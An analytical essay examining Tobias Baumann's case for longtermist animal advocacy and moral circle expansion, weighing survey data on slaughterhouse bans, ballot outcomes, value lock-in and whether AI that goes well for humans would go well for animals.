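# Tobias Baumann's case for longtermist animal advocacy and moral circle expansion

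## Tobias Baumann and the ideas behind the argument

Tobias Baumann argues that the long-term future can go well only if the people who hold power care enough about all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. On this view, animal advocates should aim for lasting changes in values and institutions, and the concern they build should eventually extend to artificial minds.

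Baumann comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He worked as a trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative artificial intelligence at University College London. He and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small research organisation, in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* page. CRS's *Team* page still listed both founders in July 2026.

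The Center for Reducing Suffering says in *About us* that its main priority is reducing s-risks, which are risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering so far. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) gives the example of computer simulations complex enough to contain sentient individuals. If those individuals suffered and somebody ran enough of these simulations, the total suffering could exceed anything in history.

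The near-term work of the Center for Reducing Suffering now concerns AI and space. In late 2026, it reported having the equivalent of about three full-time staff and said it would start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027. It also wants to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. In its *Strategic plan*, however, the centre calls itself agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI, because it is unsure whether, when and in what form powerful systems will emerge.

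### Who counts, and how that changes

A moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral consideration. In many countries it clearly includes dogs, which the law protects from cruelty, but only marginally includes broiler chickens. Moral circle expansion means giving moral consideration to more beings, or giving more of it to those already in the circle. For example, a country might extend its welfare law to fish, or strengthen its limited protection of pigs by requiring slaughterhouses to stun them before killing them.

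Moral advocacy, which Baumann also calls values spreading, is activity meant to change people's values. His examples in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* include the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on animal liberation inspired many others. Baumann also includes indirect work. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, spread his values to some extent through that work and the community website LessWrong, although he didn't set out to preach them.

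One value an advocate might spread is antispeciesism, the rejection of discrimination against beings because of their species. If a pig and a dog feel equally bad pain, an antispeciesist gives their pain equal weight. Veganism is narrower because it is a practice that concerns the animals people use, while antispeciesism also applies to wild animals, such as a deer starving in a forest.

It could also be relevant to software. Artificial sentience is the capacity of an artificial being, such as a computer program, to have experiences that feel good or bad. A simulated mouse that felt pain when its simulated leg broke would have this capacity, but a program that only printed "ouch" would not. Whether work for animals helps such beings depends on transfer of concern, in which moral concern for one group, such as farmed animals, carries over to another, such as artificial minds. For example,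 someone who gave up pork because pigs suffer might later object to tormenting a sentient program for the same reason. In *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2020), the essay that states his argument most directly, Baumann grants that it is unclear whether concern does transfer in this way.

### The two parts of longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future largely determine which actions are best. Suppose one campaign would improve the lives of a million hens this year, and another would slightly raise the chance that animals have legal rights for the next thousand years. A longtermist would judge them mainly by their effects over the thousand years. Some philosophers use a weaker definition. O'Brien (2024), in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, requires only that influencing the long-term future be one of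 the key moral priorities of our time.

In a June 2021 interview with the Sentience Institute, *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion*, Baumann separated a moral claim from an empirical one. The moral claim, which he called obvious, is that future individuals, human or animal, matter just as much as those alive now. He could see no reason why a being's suffering should count for less in 2100 than in 2021, and he likened the contrary view to discrimination based on time. He allowed that such disputes eventually come down to intuitions, as they would with a person who cared about nobody else.

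The empirical claim is that people today can affect those future lives in ways they can predict. Baumann was much less sure of it, and was "maybe 80% sold" on longtermism overall. The size of the future counts in its favour, because the future could last billions of years and, if humanity expands into space, hold far more sentient beings than the present does.

But a bigger future also contains more agents who will shape it, so the influence of any one person today may shrink as fast as the stakes grow. Baumann compared animal advocacy in Switzerland and the United States. More is at stake in the larger country, but more people compete for influence there, so the two effects seem to cancel out. If they also cancel out over time, people today might do best to work on present problems, where they have an advantage over everyone who lives later.

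To get past this, a longtermist needs some reason to think that people alive now are in an unusual position. For Baumann, the critical idea is value lock-in, an event or process after which a set of values persists for a very long time and is hard to change. O'Brien's examples include the permanent rule of a single fundamentalist religion, and a superintelligent AI that takes control of the world and enacts whatever values its designers gave it. People who act before such an event have an influence that later generations cannot weaken. Baumann was agnostic about how likely a lock-in was and how it might happen, but he found it plausible enough to give longtermism real support. He also saw the fact that all of humanity still lives on one planet as some evidence that our position is unusual.

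He added that anyone who rejects longtermism entirely has to show that there is no chance of influencing the far future, which is hard to do. This argument works against the view that nobody can influence the far future, but less well against what the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls the epistemic challenge. As O'Brien describes it, some actions may well improve the far future, but we may be unable to tell which ones.

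### Why longtermists left animals out

Neither claim is limited to a particular species, but the best-known longtermist writings, which O'Brien reviews, are almost entirely about humans. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill do not mention animals as possible objects of longtermist concern in their 2021 case for longtermism. MacAskill briefly discusses the welfare of animals alive today in his 2022 book but writes little about their future. Toby Ord proposes that humanity could one day carry animal species to other planets to save them from extinction. O'Brien, who assumes that most wild animals live bad lives, thinks this could spread a huge amount of suffering.

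Nick Beckstead is the exception, since he gave an argument for the neglect in 2013. If you help a person, that person may go on to help others, who help others in turn, and over a long enough time these indirect benefits can outweigh the original one. Giving a chicken pain relief on a factory farm produces no such benefits. O'Brien accepts this for pain relief but denies that it applies to abolishing factory farming, which would spare animals for as long as the practice would otherwise have continued. O'Brien also doubts a possible longtermist reply, that cultivated meat will end animal farming anyway, because consumers who keep their present attitudes may go on paying for "authentic" meat long after they have any need to.

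Tarsney gave two further reasons in 2020, which Browning and Veit quote and reject in *Longtermism and Animals* (2022). One is that nobody knows whether the usual longtermist projects would be good or bad for animals. The other is that counting animals would probably change his numerical results by no more than one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100).

Browning and Veit answer by comparing populations. They estimate that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> vertebrates in the oceans, 10<sup>11</sup> on land and 10<sup>10</sup> humans, which makes roughly 100,000 animals for every person, not counting insects. If the long-term future matters because of how many humans it will contain, they argue, it should matter at least as much because of how many animals it will contain. This can hold even if a fish matters much less than a human. If a typical animal's welfare counts for a thousandth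 of a person's, the animals together still count for a hundred times as much as the humans.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, though. O'Brien estimates the vertebrate population at 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, or about a thousand to a hundred thousand animals per person. At the bottom of that range, if each animal has one thousandth the weight of a human, animals together count only about as much as humans.

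The present ratio of animals to humans may not last. O'Brien considers a 2020 report by the conservation group WWF, which found an average decline of 68% in monitored vertebrate populations since 1970, but points out that it measures biodiversity rather than total numbers, and many small animals can replace a few large ones. Space is a harder problem, because much of the expected value in longtermist calculations comes from a small chance that humanity spreads across the galaxy and multiplies enormously, and humans might leave the animals behind. Browning and Veit admit that they have no simple reply. They suggest that settlers might farm animals for protein or create whole ecosystems on other planets, and that longtermists in particular should take small probabilities of vast outcomes seriously. This is a fair point against anyone who reasons this way about humans, and it is enough to keep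 animals in the calculation, but it leaves open whether they would outnumber people in space.

Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, rely less on the ratio. They first argue that longtermism, properly defined, is compatible with any view about what is valuable, and that anyone who gives animals even reduced weight has to ask how animals will fare. They then describe how things could get worse for animals. Humans already kill more than eighty billion land vertebrates and some two trillion aquatic ones a year for their own use, and even if the yearly figure fell, the total over a very long future could be immense. Synthetic biology might produce new animals whose design causes them chronic pain, or organisms so unfamiliar that nobody notices they are suffering. Humans might also carry wild animals into space. An Israeli spacecraft that crashed on the Moon in 2019 had tardigrades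 on board, microscopic animals known for surviving extreme conditions.

Baumann shares the premise that nonhumans vastly outnumber humans, but he bases his argument on power. Humans hold all of it, so how everyone else fares depends on what powerful humans value.

### The Sentience Institute and the order of the writings

The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles expand, published the 2021 interview with Baumann, conducted by its researcher Jamie Harris. Its co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis has argued in the journal *Futures* that moral circle expansion deserves high priority. The institute is still active and, in *Expanding humanity's moral circle*, names moral circle expansion and digital minds as its particular subjects.

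Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, says the institute now focuses on digital minds, which it defines as digital systems that appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning and emotion. This category is wider than artificial sentience, since a chatbot can appear to have emotions without feeling anything. Most of the work Pauketat reports concerns how people see and relate to AI systems, though the institute has also continued a survey on animals and food that began in 2017. In April 2026 it announced *Digital Companionship*, a paper by Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) on how people use AI companions and assistants.

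Baumann's own writings on the subject span about five years. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, published on 5 July 2017, lists expanding the moral circle as one of five candidate values to spread, alongside consequentialism, particular ethical views, general altruism and the idea of reducing s-risks. Animals became the main focus in *Longtermism and animal advocacy*, which CRS published on 11 November 2020, the year of its founding.

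The Sentience Institute released its first interview with Baumann, mostly about which causes deserve priority, on 23 June 2021. A second interview, dated 28 July, covered what longtermism means in practice for animal advocates. *How the animal movement could do even more good*, published on 1 March 2022, offers advice to the movement and draws heavily on Vinding's book *Reasoned Politics*. In October, Baumann announced *Avoiding the Worst*, a book meant as a single comprehensive introduction to s-risks. One of its eleven chapters is about moral advocacy, in a part that also covers politics and emerging technologies, so by then he was presenting moral advocacy as one of several ways to prevent s-risks.

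Suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, motivates all this work. Someone who holds such a view might choose to spare one person a year of torture rather than bring a thousand very happy people into existence. Baumann endorsed suffering-focused ethics in the 2017 essay, but he means his 2020 argument to hold under any view of what counts as a good outcome. He notes that people who hope for a utopia also have reason to widen the moral circle, because very good futures are far more likely if attitudes to animals change.

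Baumann states at the outset that his argument starts from a moral view that rejects speciesism and gives equal weight to the interests of future individuals. People who care mostly about happiness can accept this view as readily as people who care mostly about suffering. But people who think only humans matter would first need an argument like the one Horta and Rozas make, that sentience is enough to give a being a moral claim.

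## Why Baumann thinks animal advocacy matters for the long-term future, and how it should change

Baumann set out the core of his argument in a few sentences of the 2020 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nonhuman beings far outnumber humans.
2. Humans hold all political power.
3. The values of powerful people are arguably the most basic factor in how the future goes. Technology matters too, but values determine how people use it.
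4. Therefore, good outcomes are possible only if those in power care enough about all sentient beings.

Baumann accepts that the ratio in the first premise may change, but he thinks humans are unlikely ever to be the most numerous beings. His argument therefore doesn't depend on the premise staying exactly as it is now.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The first two establish only that humans control what happens to nonhumans, and nonhumans could still do well by luck. If cultivated meat, grown from animal cells without slaughter, became much cheaper than ordinary meat, farms might close without anyone caring more about pigs. Baumann grants that animal farming in its current form could become obsolete this way. But cheap cultivated meat would not help a deer with parasites or whatever beings a future industry finds it profitable to use, so their welfare would still depend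 on people's values.

Even so, showing that a good future needs something does not show that longtermists should work on it. A good future also needs enough food, but it does not follow that longtermists should take up farming. Baumann gave part of the case for working on people's values in the 2017 essay, where he argued that a little concern for suffering may prevent much of it. Most people care little about farmed animals, yet their societies have basic welfare laws and require stunning before slaughter. He thought such measures prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur, though he still called factory farming horrific. If the first improvements are the easiest, advocates may not have to convert everyone, because a small minority who care could secure much of the benefit.

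He added that the concern must be consistent. People who love dogs and cats mostly do nothing for hens, so their compassion, however strong, leaves out most animals. Baumann gave no estimate of how much suffering existing measures prevent, and the claim is doubtful for stunning, since a caged hen spends far longer in the cage than at the slaughterhouse.

His other reason is that moral advocacy can be useful whichever technology or crisis matters most, because people who come to care about all sentient beings can act on that concern. Work on the risks of advanced AI is useful only if AI turns out to be pivotal. This advantage of advocacy has shrunk since 2017, because it is now much harder to doubt that AI is pivotal. The argument also depends on the assumptions that advocacy adds to the number of people with the right values, that better values lead to better actions, and that human values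 keep some influence over the future. Baumann gave a possible counterexample to the second assumption: many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, although wild animals suffer there.

The 2020 essay considers two objections that would make much of this work unnecessary. One is that future people might reflect carefully on ethics and come to care about all sentient beings without help from anyone today. Baumann replies that nobody can be confident of this, because economic pressures or selfish interests may shape the future instead. He is right that such reflection isn't guaranteed, but the more likely it is, the less advocacy adds.

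A low degree of concern might also be enough. With very powerful technology, people who care only slightly about animals might be able to spare them with almost no sacrifice, or reach a compromise with people who care more. This reverses the 2017 argument. If a little concern is enough, a small increase in it is valuable, but people are also more likely to reach that level without help. Baumann calls the possibility "far from clear" and adds that somebody would still have to secure that low level of concern and workable ways of reaching compromises.

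Baumann concludes only that expanding the moral circle is a "plausible longtermist priority area". Whether it is the best one depends on five questions he leaves open: how far advocates can change society, whether they can influence the distant future at all, whether values will lock in or keep drifting, how well other interventions work, and how urgent it is to expand the moral circle.

Baumann takes longtermism seriously in large part because a value lock-in is possible, but his argument about animals does not assume that one will happen. He does want advocates to aim at "locking in persistent moral consideration of nonhuman sentient beings". A lock-in could protect what advocates had won, but it could be disastrous if it came before attitudes to animals improved. If no lock-in is near, today's advocates could spend their time learning more and leave the campaigning to their successors.

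### What he asks advocates to do

Baumann thinks the work that helps animals most today is very unlikely to also be the best work for the distant future. The biggest change he recommends is to care more about whether the movement eventually succeeds than about how soon. A welfare reform in 2025 rather than 2030 spares animals five years of harm, which he considers very valuable, but the earlier date matters little in the long run unless the reform has lasting effects. He also gives less weight to how many animals each industry uses now, because those numbers will change over time.

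The exception for lasting effects may be large. The Sentience Institute collected the evidence on strategy debates in 2017 and judged that most researchers in the field expected welfare reforms to build momentum rather than complacency. If they are right, an early reform also raises the chance of later ones. And if values could lock in soon, a slow movement may miss its chance, so the advice depends on how urgent change is, which Baumann leaves open.

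Animal advocacy may take generations to succeed, so the movement has to last that long. In his second 2021 interview, Sentience Institute's *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on global priorities research*, Baumann called the work "a marathon, not a sprint" and warned above all against a permanent backlash. He worried that advocates were tying their cause to other contentious politics, perhaps including social justice. By 2022 he was advising them to avoid partisan language so they wouldn't put off the conservatives and libertarians who also care about animals. He preferred names like the Dutch Party for the Animals, which describes a goal many people share, to names like "Vegan Party".

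At least some farm policies appeal across party lines. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* describes a study in which US candidates who proposed stronger farm animal regulations could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, including 55% among conservatives. The Sentience Institute's review offers a historical precedent in the British campaigners against slavery, who ignored their major differences on other issues and focused on their shared goal.

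Baumann also prefers antispeciesism to veganism as the message, because nobody knows which beings will matter most in the long run. They may be wild animals, artificial minds, or insects and other invertebrates, if these are sentient. He told the Sentience Institute that the neglect of wild animals was a major blind spot of the movement. The Sentience Institute noted in its review that people who change their diet for their health may change back if the medical evidence changes, and that environmental arguments for a vegan diet can lead people to value ecosystems over the animals in them. Baumann concedes that antispeciesism is more abstract than dietary advice, but it promotes the concern he wants more directly.

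In 2022 Baumann also advised advocates to talk mainly about what society ought to do, and less about what each person eats. Part of the reason is that some meat eaters dislike vegans because they think vegans look down on them, whereas advocates can propose a change in the law without accusing anyone in particular. In the interview he favoured political work even over corporate campaigns, in which advocates press companies to make changes such as no longer buying eggs from caged hens. Most of the researchers whose views the Sentience Institute summarised also favoured messages about institutional change, but they were a small group. The institute cautioned that their agreement did not make a view highly likely to be correct, and Baumann relied more on a survey.

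### How many people would ban slaughterhouses?

*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) covered 1,094 US adults, a sample balanced to match the census. Among those who gave an opinion, 48.9% agreed at least somewhat with a ban on factory farming and 47.4% with a ban on slaughterhouses. But 97.5% agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do. Baumann concluded that advocates who ask for dietary change often choose the approach that meets the most resistance, though he acknowledged that respondents might not have thought through what a ban would mean.

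Other answers in the same survey undercut that comparison. Respondents were more likely to agree that people should eat fewer animal-based foods (66.9%), or to say they were trying to do so themselves (54.0%), than to support either ban. Nearly all rejected the idea that others have a right to tell them what to eat, and a ban on slaughterhouses would go further by taking away most of the choice.

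The ban figures also have problems. Anthis asked everyone the questions in the same order, so people answered questions about their discomfort with the food industry and animals' capacity for pain before the ones about bans. The percentages also leave out people with no opinion. Including them lowers support for banning slaughterhouses to 43%, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a 2022 study that examined, among others, Baumann's use of the survey.

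Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray of Oklahoma State University thought the original results "seemed outrageous" and repeated the questions in 2018, getting almost the same answer. They then asked supporters of a slaughterhouse ban whether they had known that livestock are killed in slaughterhouses and that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said no, and excluding them reduced support from 47% to 34%. The researchers considered even 34% an overestimate, because the earlier questions might have made people seem less keen on meat than they were (Illinois Extension, 2018).

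Question order may matter less than they feared. In *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, Britton and Norwood (2022) tested how much people's earlier answers affect their later ones and found only small effects. Spelling out the consequences seems to matter more. Neil Dullaghan, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, roughly tallied part of Britton and Norwood's data and found that 26% of one group supported a slaughterhouse ban, while only 18% of another group agreed when the statement added that they would stop eating meat.

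Rethink Priorities worded the question more like one a voter might see. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, followed by an argument from each side. Supporters said that killing animals for meat is wrong, and opponents said that people have a right to eat meat and that a ban isn't needed to prevent cruelty. Of 2,698 US respondents, who also had to explain their answer, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it. In an experiment with 700 people, support was 20.4% among those who did not have to explain their answer and 7.9% among those who did, but the margins of error overlapped.

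Jacy Reese Anthis, who had run the original survey, replied that no wording is neutral and that these arguments were less favourable to a ban than others would be. In the 2021 round of the survey, one question presented a ban on all animal farming as a way to reduce harm to humans and animals, and gave consumers' wish for familiar meat as the argument against it. The average answer was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly in favour. His reply is fair, and it counts against treating either 15.7% or 47% as the true figure.

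Votes are a harder test than surveys because they can close a slaughterhouse. In November 2024, 35.74% of Denver voters backed a ban on slaughterhouses, according to the unofficial results in Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*. That is more than twice the support Rethink Priorities found in its larger survey. But Denver leans left, and the Sentience Institute found in 2020 that people on the left are more opposed to animal farming. The measure would also have closed only one plant, and Denver residents could still have bought meat from elsewhere.

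In the same election, voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large factory farms by 85% to 15%, according to Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)*. Animal farming is a huge business in Sonoma. Berkeley passed a ban on factory farms, but it had none to close, as the news site Sentient pointed out. The surveys and the Denver vote suggest that between a sixth and a third of Americans would support a national ban on slaughterhouses if they understood it, which is well short of almost half.

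In 2022, Baumann also suggested that people might consider abolition too radical only because almost nobody dares to call for it, and he proposed publicising the survey to encourage more people to speak up. If support is really that much lower, the publicity would give people a false impression of public opinion, and the first lost vote would reveal the error.

Milder institutional proposals poll better. About 45% of US adults supported Senator Booker's plan to ban new large factory farms and phase out existing ones by 2040, according to Faunalytics' *Support For Animal Welfare As A Policy Priority*. In a 2023 survey by the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, reported by Sentient, 75% favoured a ban on new factory farms. These polls may also overstate support, but they support Baumann's preference for institutional change more than his choice of which change to demand.

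### Opposition, and the demand for abolition

In 2017 Baumann expected compassionate values to meet little organised resistance. He wrote that many people disagree with antispeciesism, but that there was "no anti-antispeciesism movement" fighting for the opposite.

Laws that animal advocates propose do meet organised resistance. A campaign called "Stop the Ban. Protect Jobs" opposed Denver's proposed slaughterhouse ban, and the campaign's spokesperson accused activists from other states of using "dark money" against a local company, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *Denver Voters Reject Slaughterhouse Ban* (2024). Denver7 reported that more than 160 jobs were at stake. In Oregon, advocates tried to get a ban on hunting, fishing, livestock farming and animal research onto the November 2026 ballot. The proposal drew wide criticism, and Shumway's *Oregon's IP 28 won't be on November ballots*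 (2026) reported that its backers failed to collect enough valid signatures.

Opponents of cultivated meat have also won laws, including bans on its sale. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, found that the industry had some unlikely allies among ranchers. But according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026), a federal appeals court has since upheld Florida's complete ban, which is likely to encourage similar restrictions in other states. The ruling matters to Baumann's argument because cultivated meat was his example of a technology that could satisfy many values at once. Where its sale is illegal, people who care only a little about animals lose an easy way to act on that concern.

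The Denver campaigners talked about jobs and outsiders, and did not need to claim that animals have no moral importance. To that extent, Baumann's distinction between disagreeing with an idea and fighting for its opposite holds. But it should not much reassure a movement that wants to change laws, because a company facing closure will fight the law whatever its owners think of the ethics.

Moral arguments can also change the people who make them. In experiments reported in *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization* (2020), Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues had 588 people write arguments for their own views on migration and climate change, some in moral terms and others in practical ones, such as economic costs. Those who argued in moral terms ended up with more extreme attitudes and were more willing to try to persuade others. The effect came from appealing to moral concerns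 such as harm and fairness, rather than from expressing outrage or gaining confidence.

Antispeciesism is a moral message, so something similar may happen to its advocates, though the experiments did not cover animals or measure how listeners react. Stronger conviction could even help a movement that has to last for generations, as long as others can still work with its members.

Given this, two parts of Baumann's 2022 advice seem hard to combine. He recommended calling for the abolition of slaughterhouses, and thought marches and protests might work better with that focus, but he also told advocates to avoid needless controversy. He saw no conflict, because he thought a movement could be assertive about animals and still be friendly and cooperative. That may be true of its tone, but the opponents in Denver were defending a company and its workers, and a friendlier campaign would still have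 sought to close the plant.

The two pieces of advice fit together much better if nearly half the public already wants abolition, since the demand then only sounds radical. But Rethink Priorities found two thirds against it, which makes it a very divisive demand. There is still a case for making it, because confrontation seems to have helped the US movements against slavery, for women's suffrage and for civil rights, according to evidence the Sentience Institute gathered. But British campaigners against slavery held no public demonstrations until their specific goal had broad support. The British example is the better guide for someone as worried about a permanent backlash as Baumann is. Advocates who followed it would first press for the regulations that conservatives also support, and march for abolition once many more people wanted it.

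## Whether changed values would last and do good

Baumann calls moral circle expansion a plausible priority for longtermists. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, tentatively ranks it above AI alignment, the effort to make a very capable AI behave as its designers intend. Longtermists at the time usually prioritized alignment, mostly because they feared a misaligned AI would wipe out humanity.

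Anthis answered that preventing extinction is only as valuable as the future it preserves, and he put the expected value of that future close to zero. He did not expect ordinary animal farming to last, because it is inefficient. He worried more about new kinds of exploitation, such as powerful people using sentient programs for labour, experiments or entertainment. Better technology might not end this, because people seem to like having power over other beings.

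Anthis also argued that moral circle expansion was neglected. In 2018 he knew of one organisation in effective altruism that explicitly worked on it for the sake of the far future, his own Sentience Institute, while many worked on alignment. But the comparison depends on which groups are counted. The leading animal charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the roughly $6.6 million that went to alignment. Anthis conceded that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and he considered this the best argument against his position. He described most of his judgments as intuitions.

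Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, defend the strategy as a way to reduce s-risks. People might one day exploit artificial beings for construction projects across the galaxy much as they exploit chickens now, and would be less likely to do so if they cared about those beings. Anthis and Paez also call technical AI research a promising way to reduce s-risks, so their case for moral circle expansion doesn't depend on alignment work being a poor use of resources.

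In 2017, Baumann was "fairly agnostic" about whether advocacy or direct work on technology does more good. He suspected that work on technology would have more impact if someone could find a targeted and reliably beneficial way to shape it, but such opportunities are hard to find. He suggested combining the two by influencing the values of the people who shape technology.

### Would the change last?

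The case assumes that advocates can make lasting changes to values. In a 2017 essay, Baumann considers the possibility that values return to their old balance after a disturbance, as an ecosystem does. Campaigns can also provoke opposition. The Westboro Baptist Church, for example, may have created more gay-rights activists by campaigning against gay people. Most positions that people advocated in the past no longer matter to anyone.

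Baumann replied that democracy, feminism and anti-racism all spread at least partly because people campaigned for them. He granted that values evolve chaotically, but thought the effect of a small push might grow over time as new activists recruited others. This is possible, but in a chaotic system the effect can also grow into something the activists never wanted. A large effect in 500 years is a reason to act now only if advocates can tell that it will probably be good.

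Baumann's better reply does not depend on changed values lasting. He argues that advocacy produces altruistic people who may help steer decisive events in the coming decades, including the development of AI, and their help would count even if public opinion later reverted. But this makes advocacy mainly a form of recruitment, and someone recruiting for this purpose would look for future officials and engineers, which is quite different from persuading the public to support new laws for animals.

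By June 2021 Baumann was questioning whether even the abolition of factory farming would last through the centuries. He told the Sentience Institute that this uncertainty was no "deal breaker", because many long-term projects share it. That is a fair defence against other longtermists, but it doesn't answer someone who would rather spend the money on hens alive today.

Anthis and Paez worry less about reversal because they think society is unlikely to stop caring about groups that have already made major gains, such as women, people of colour and children. They consider stagnation more likely, with a moral circle that keeps growing but never reaches every sentient being. But the history they recount includes a reversal. Some Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights, and modern philosophers later left them out. Animals also cannot vote to defend their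 gains, as women and people of colour can.

Others doubt that advocacy causes values to change. They think values follow material conditions, so slavery ended because industry made slaves unnecessary, and cheap cultivated meat will do more for pigs than any moral argument. Baumann replied that values also affect material conditions, since concern for animals speeds up the development of cultivated meat. Anthis and Paez point out that the British slave trade was still highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807, and they conclude that a moral movement was the main cause of abolition. This is good evidence that a moral movement can end a profitable practice, but weaker evidence about what keeps the practice from returning, because industrial economies may have made abolition much easier to sustain.

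### Is it a zero-sum contest?

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that lasting changes in social values would "not be particularly desirable" even if advocates could bring them about. According to Anthis and Paez, his two main reasons were that people's values change when they reflect and that groups promoting competing values may cancel each other out.

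The point about reflection is strongest if reflection leads everyone to the same values, because advocacy would then only change how soon they reached them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that we shouldn't expect people to converge on doing whatever is best, even under reasonably good conditions. If that is right, the values people start with may still matter.

Baumann replied to the objection about rivalry that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise the total welfare in the world, and most people lose little if their neighbours become more altruistic. Advocacy can also prompt reflection, which is useful whatever people's values, and groups with different priorities can still compromise in a parliament. In 2021 he acknowledged that there was "something to" the objection. Anthis similarly replied that nobody had ever told him, "But I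 like to keep my moral circle small!" He took this to mean that few people deeply value a narrow circle.

But the Denver slaughterhouse campaign showed that people can fight hard for their jobs without holding any such value, so the contest can be close to zero-sum for the people in it. It is not zero-sum once animals are counted, because they may gain far more than the workers and owners lose. This answer will only persuade someone who already gives animals considerable weight, and how much weight they deserve is part of the dispute.

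Another problem, raised by a reader from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure well-being, is that the 2020 essay's argument would still make sense if "well-being measurement" replaced "animal advocacy" throughout. The same might be true of education, peace building and democratic institutions. Another reader replied that people can press for reforms that benefit themselves, whereas animals depend entirely on others to do so. This difference is real and fits Baumann's emphasis on power. But he has never claimed that animal advocacy is unique, and in the June interview he said that improving politics or reducing polarisation would also help in many possible futures.

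### How long would failure last?

Baumann advises advocates to care more about whether they eventually succeed than about how soon. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the movement has a 50% chance of eventually winning lasting concern for all sentient beings. If one project would make that success come five years sooner, provided it comes at all, the project gains 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 expected years of a better world.

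Another project would raise the chance of victory by one percentage point. Its value depends on how long failure would last:

| If failure would last | Raising the chance by one point gains | Bringing victory forward gains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 250 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 2.5 years |

Baumann's advice is therefore right unless later generations would correct a failure within 250 years. The exact threshold comes from the invented inputs, and it would be lower if future centuries contained many more beings than this one. Still, advocates who expect society to adopt these values within a century anyway should mostly try to speed up the change.

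A value lock-in would make failure last. Anthis described two ways a lock-in might happen besides through an AI with fixed values. Humanity could send out spacecraft too fast for later moral progress to catch up with them, or society could become so large and scattered that social movements no longer worked.

But a lock-in also makes speed more important, because speed can then determine whether a movement ever succeeds. If values become fixed in 2042, a movement on course to win in 2045 will fail permanently, but it would succeed if it could win five years earlier. Anthis and Paez argue more generally that faster progress can change where society ends up by changing which values people hold when the lock-in comes.

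### Baumann's patience and the pace of AI

In 2021 Baumann was sceptical of claims that AI would transform the world within a few years or settle the future at a single moment. He did not see GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as much of a sign of general intelligence, and he thought machines would overtake people at different skills at different times.

In his July interview with the Sentience Institute, Baumann said it would be "quite wrong" to expect AI programmers to rule the world. He argued that customers who disliked one company's product could go to another, governments would regulate the industry, and programmers would largely take their views about animals from the society around them. But he agreed that if AI arrived as a single invention, it would make a lot of sense to work on the values of the people building it.

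He was also sympathetic to patient philanthropy (investing resources now to spend more later) because s-risks were presumably still fairly far away. He added that building a movement is also a kind of investment, since new advocates recruit others, though he thought this picture was probably too simple.

The case for waiting is much weaker now. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Baumann was right that progress would be uneven. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models. But uneven progress can still be fast, so money saved for 2060 may arrive too late.

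There is some evidence that AI developers can take up concern for animals before the public does. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare to the constitution for its Claude models. This addition falls far short of locking in good values, but it fits Baumann's 2017 suggestion better than his later plan to save and wait.

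### If AI goes well for people, will it go well for animals?

From 23 to 29 March 2026, members of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all mental tasks at least as well as people. If the statement were true, advocates could leave much of the work to people who are trying to make AI safe for humans.

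Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, let voters decide for themselves what "goes well" meant. One participant, Steven Rouk, read the final vote as leaning slightly towards disagreement. He saw clusters of people who mostly disagreed or slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would be.

Eckerström Liedholm estimated about a 30% chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans, thinking mainly of wild animals. He thought the most likely good outcome for people was an AI with roughly the values of an average person today, which permit factory farming and largely ignore suffering in the wild. He expected no meaningful improvement for animals if those values were locked in. He also thought an early AGI would be worse for animals because people would have less time to change their minds.

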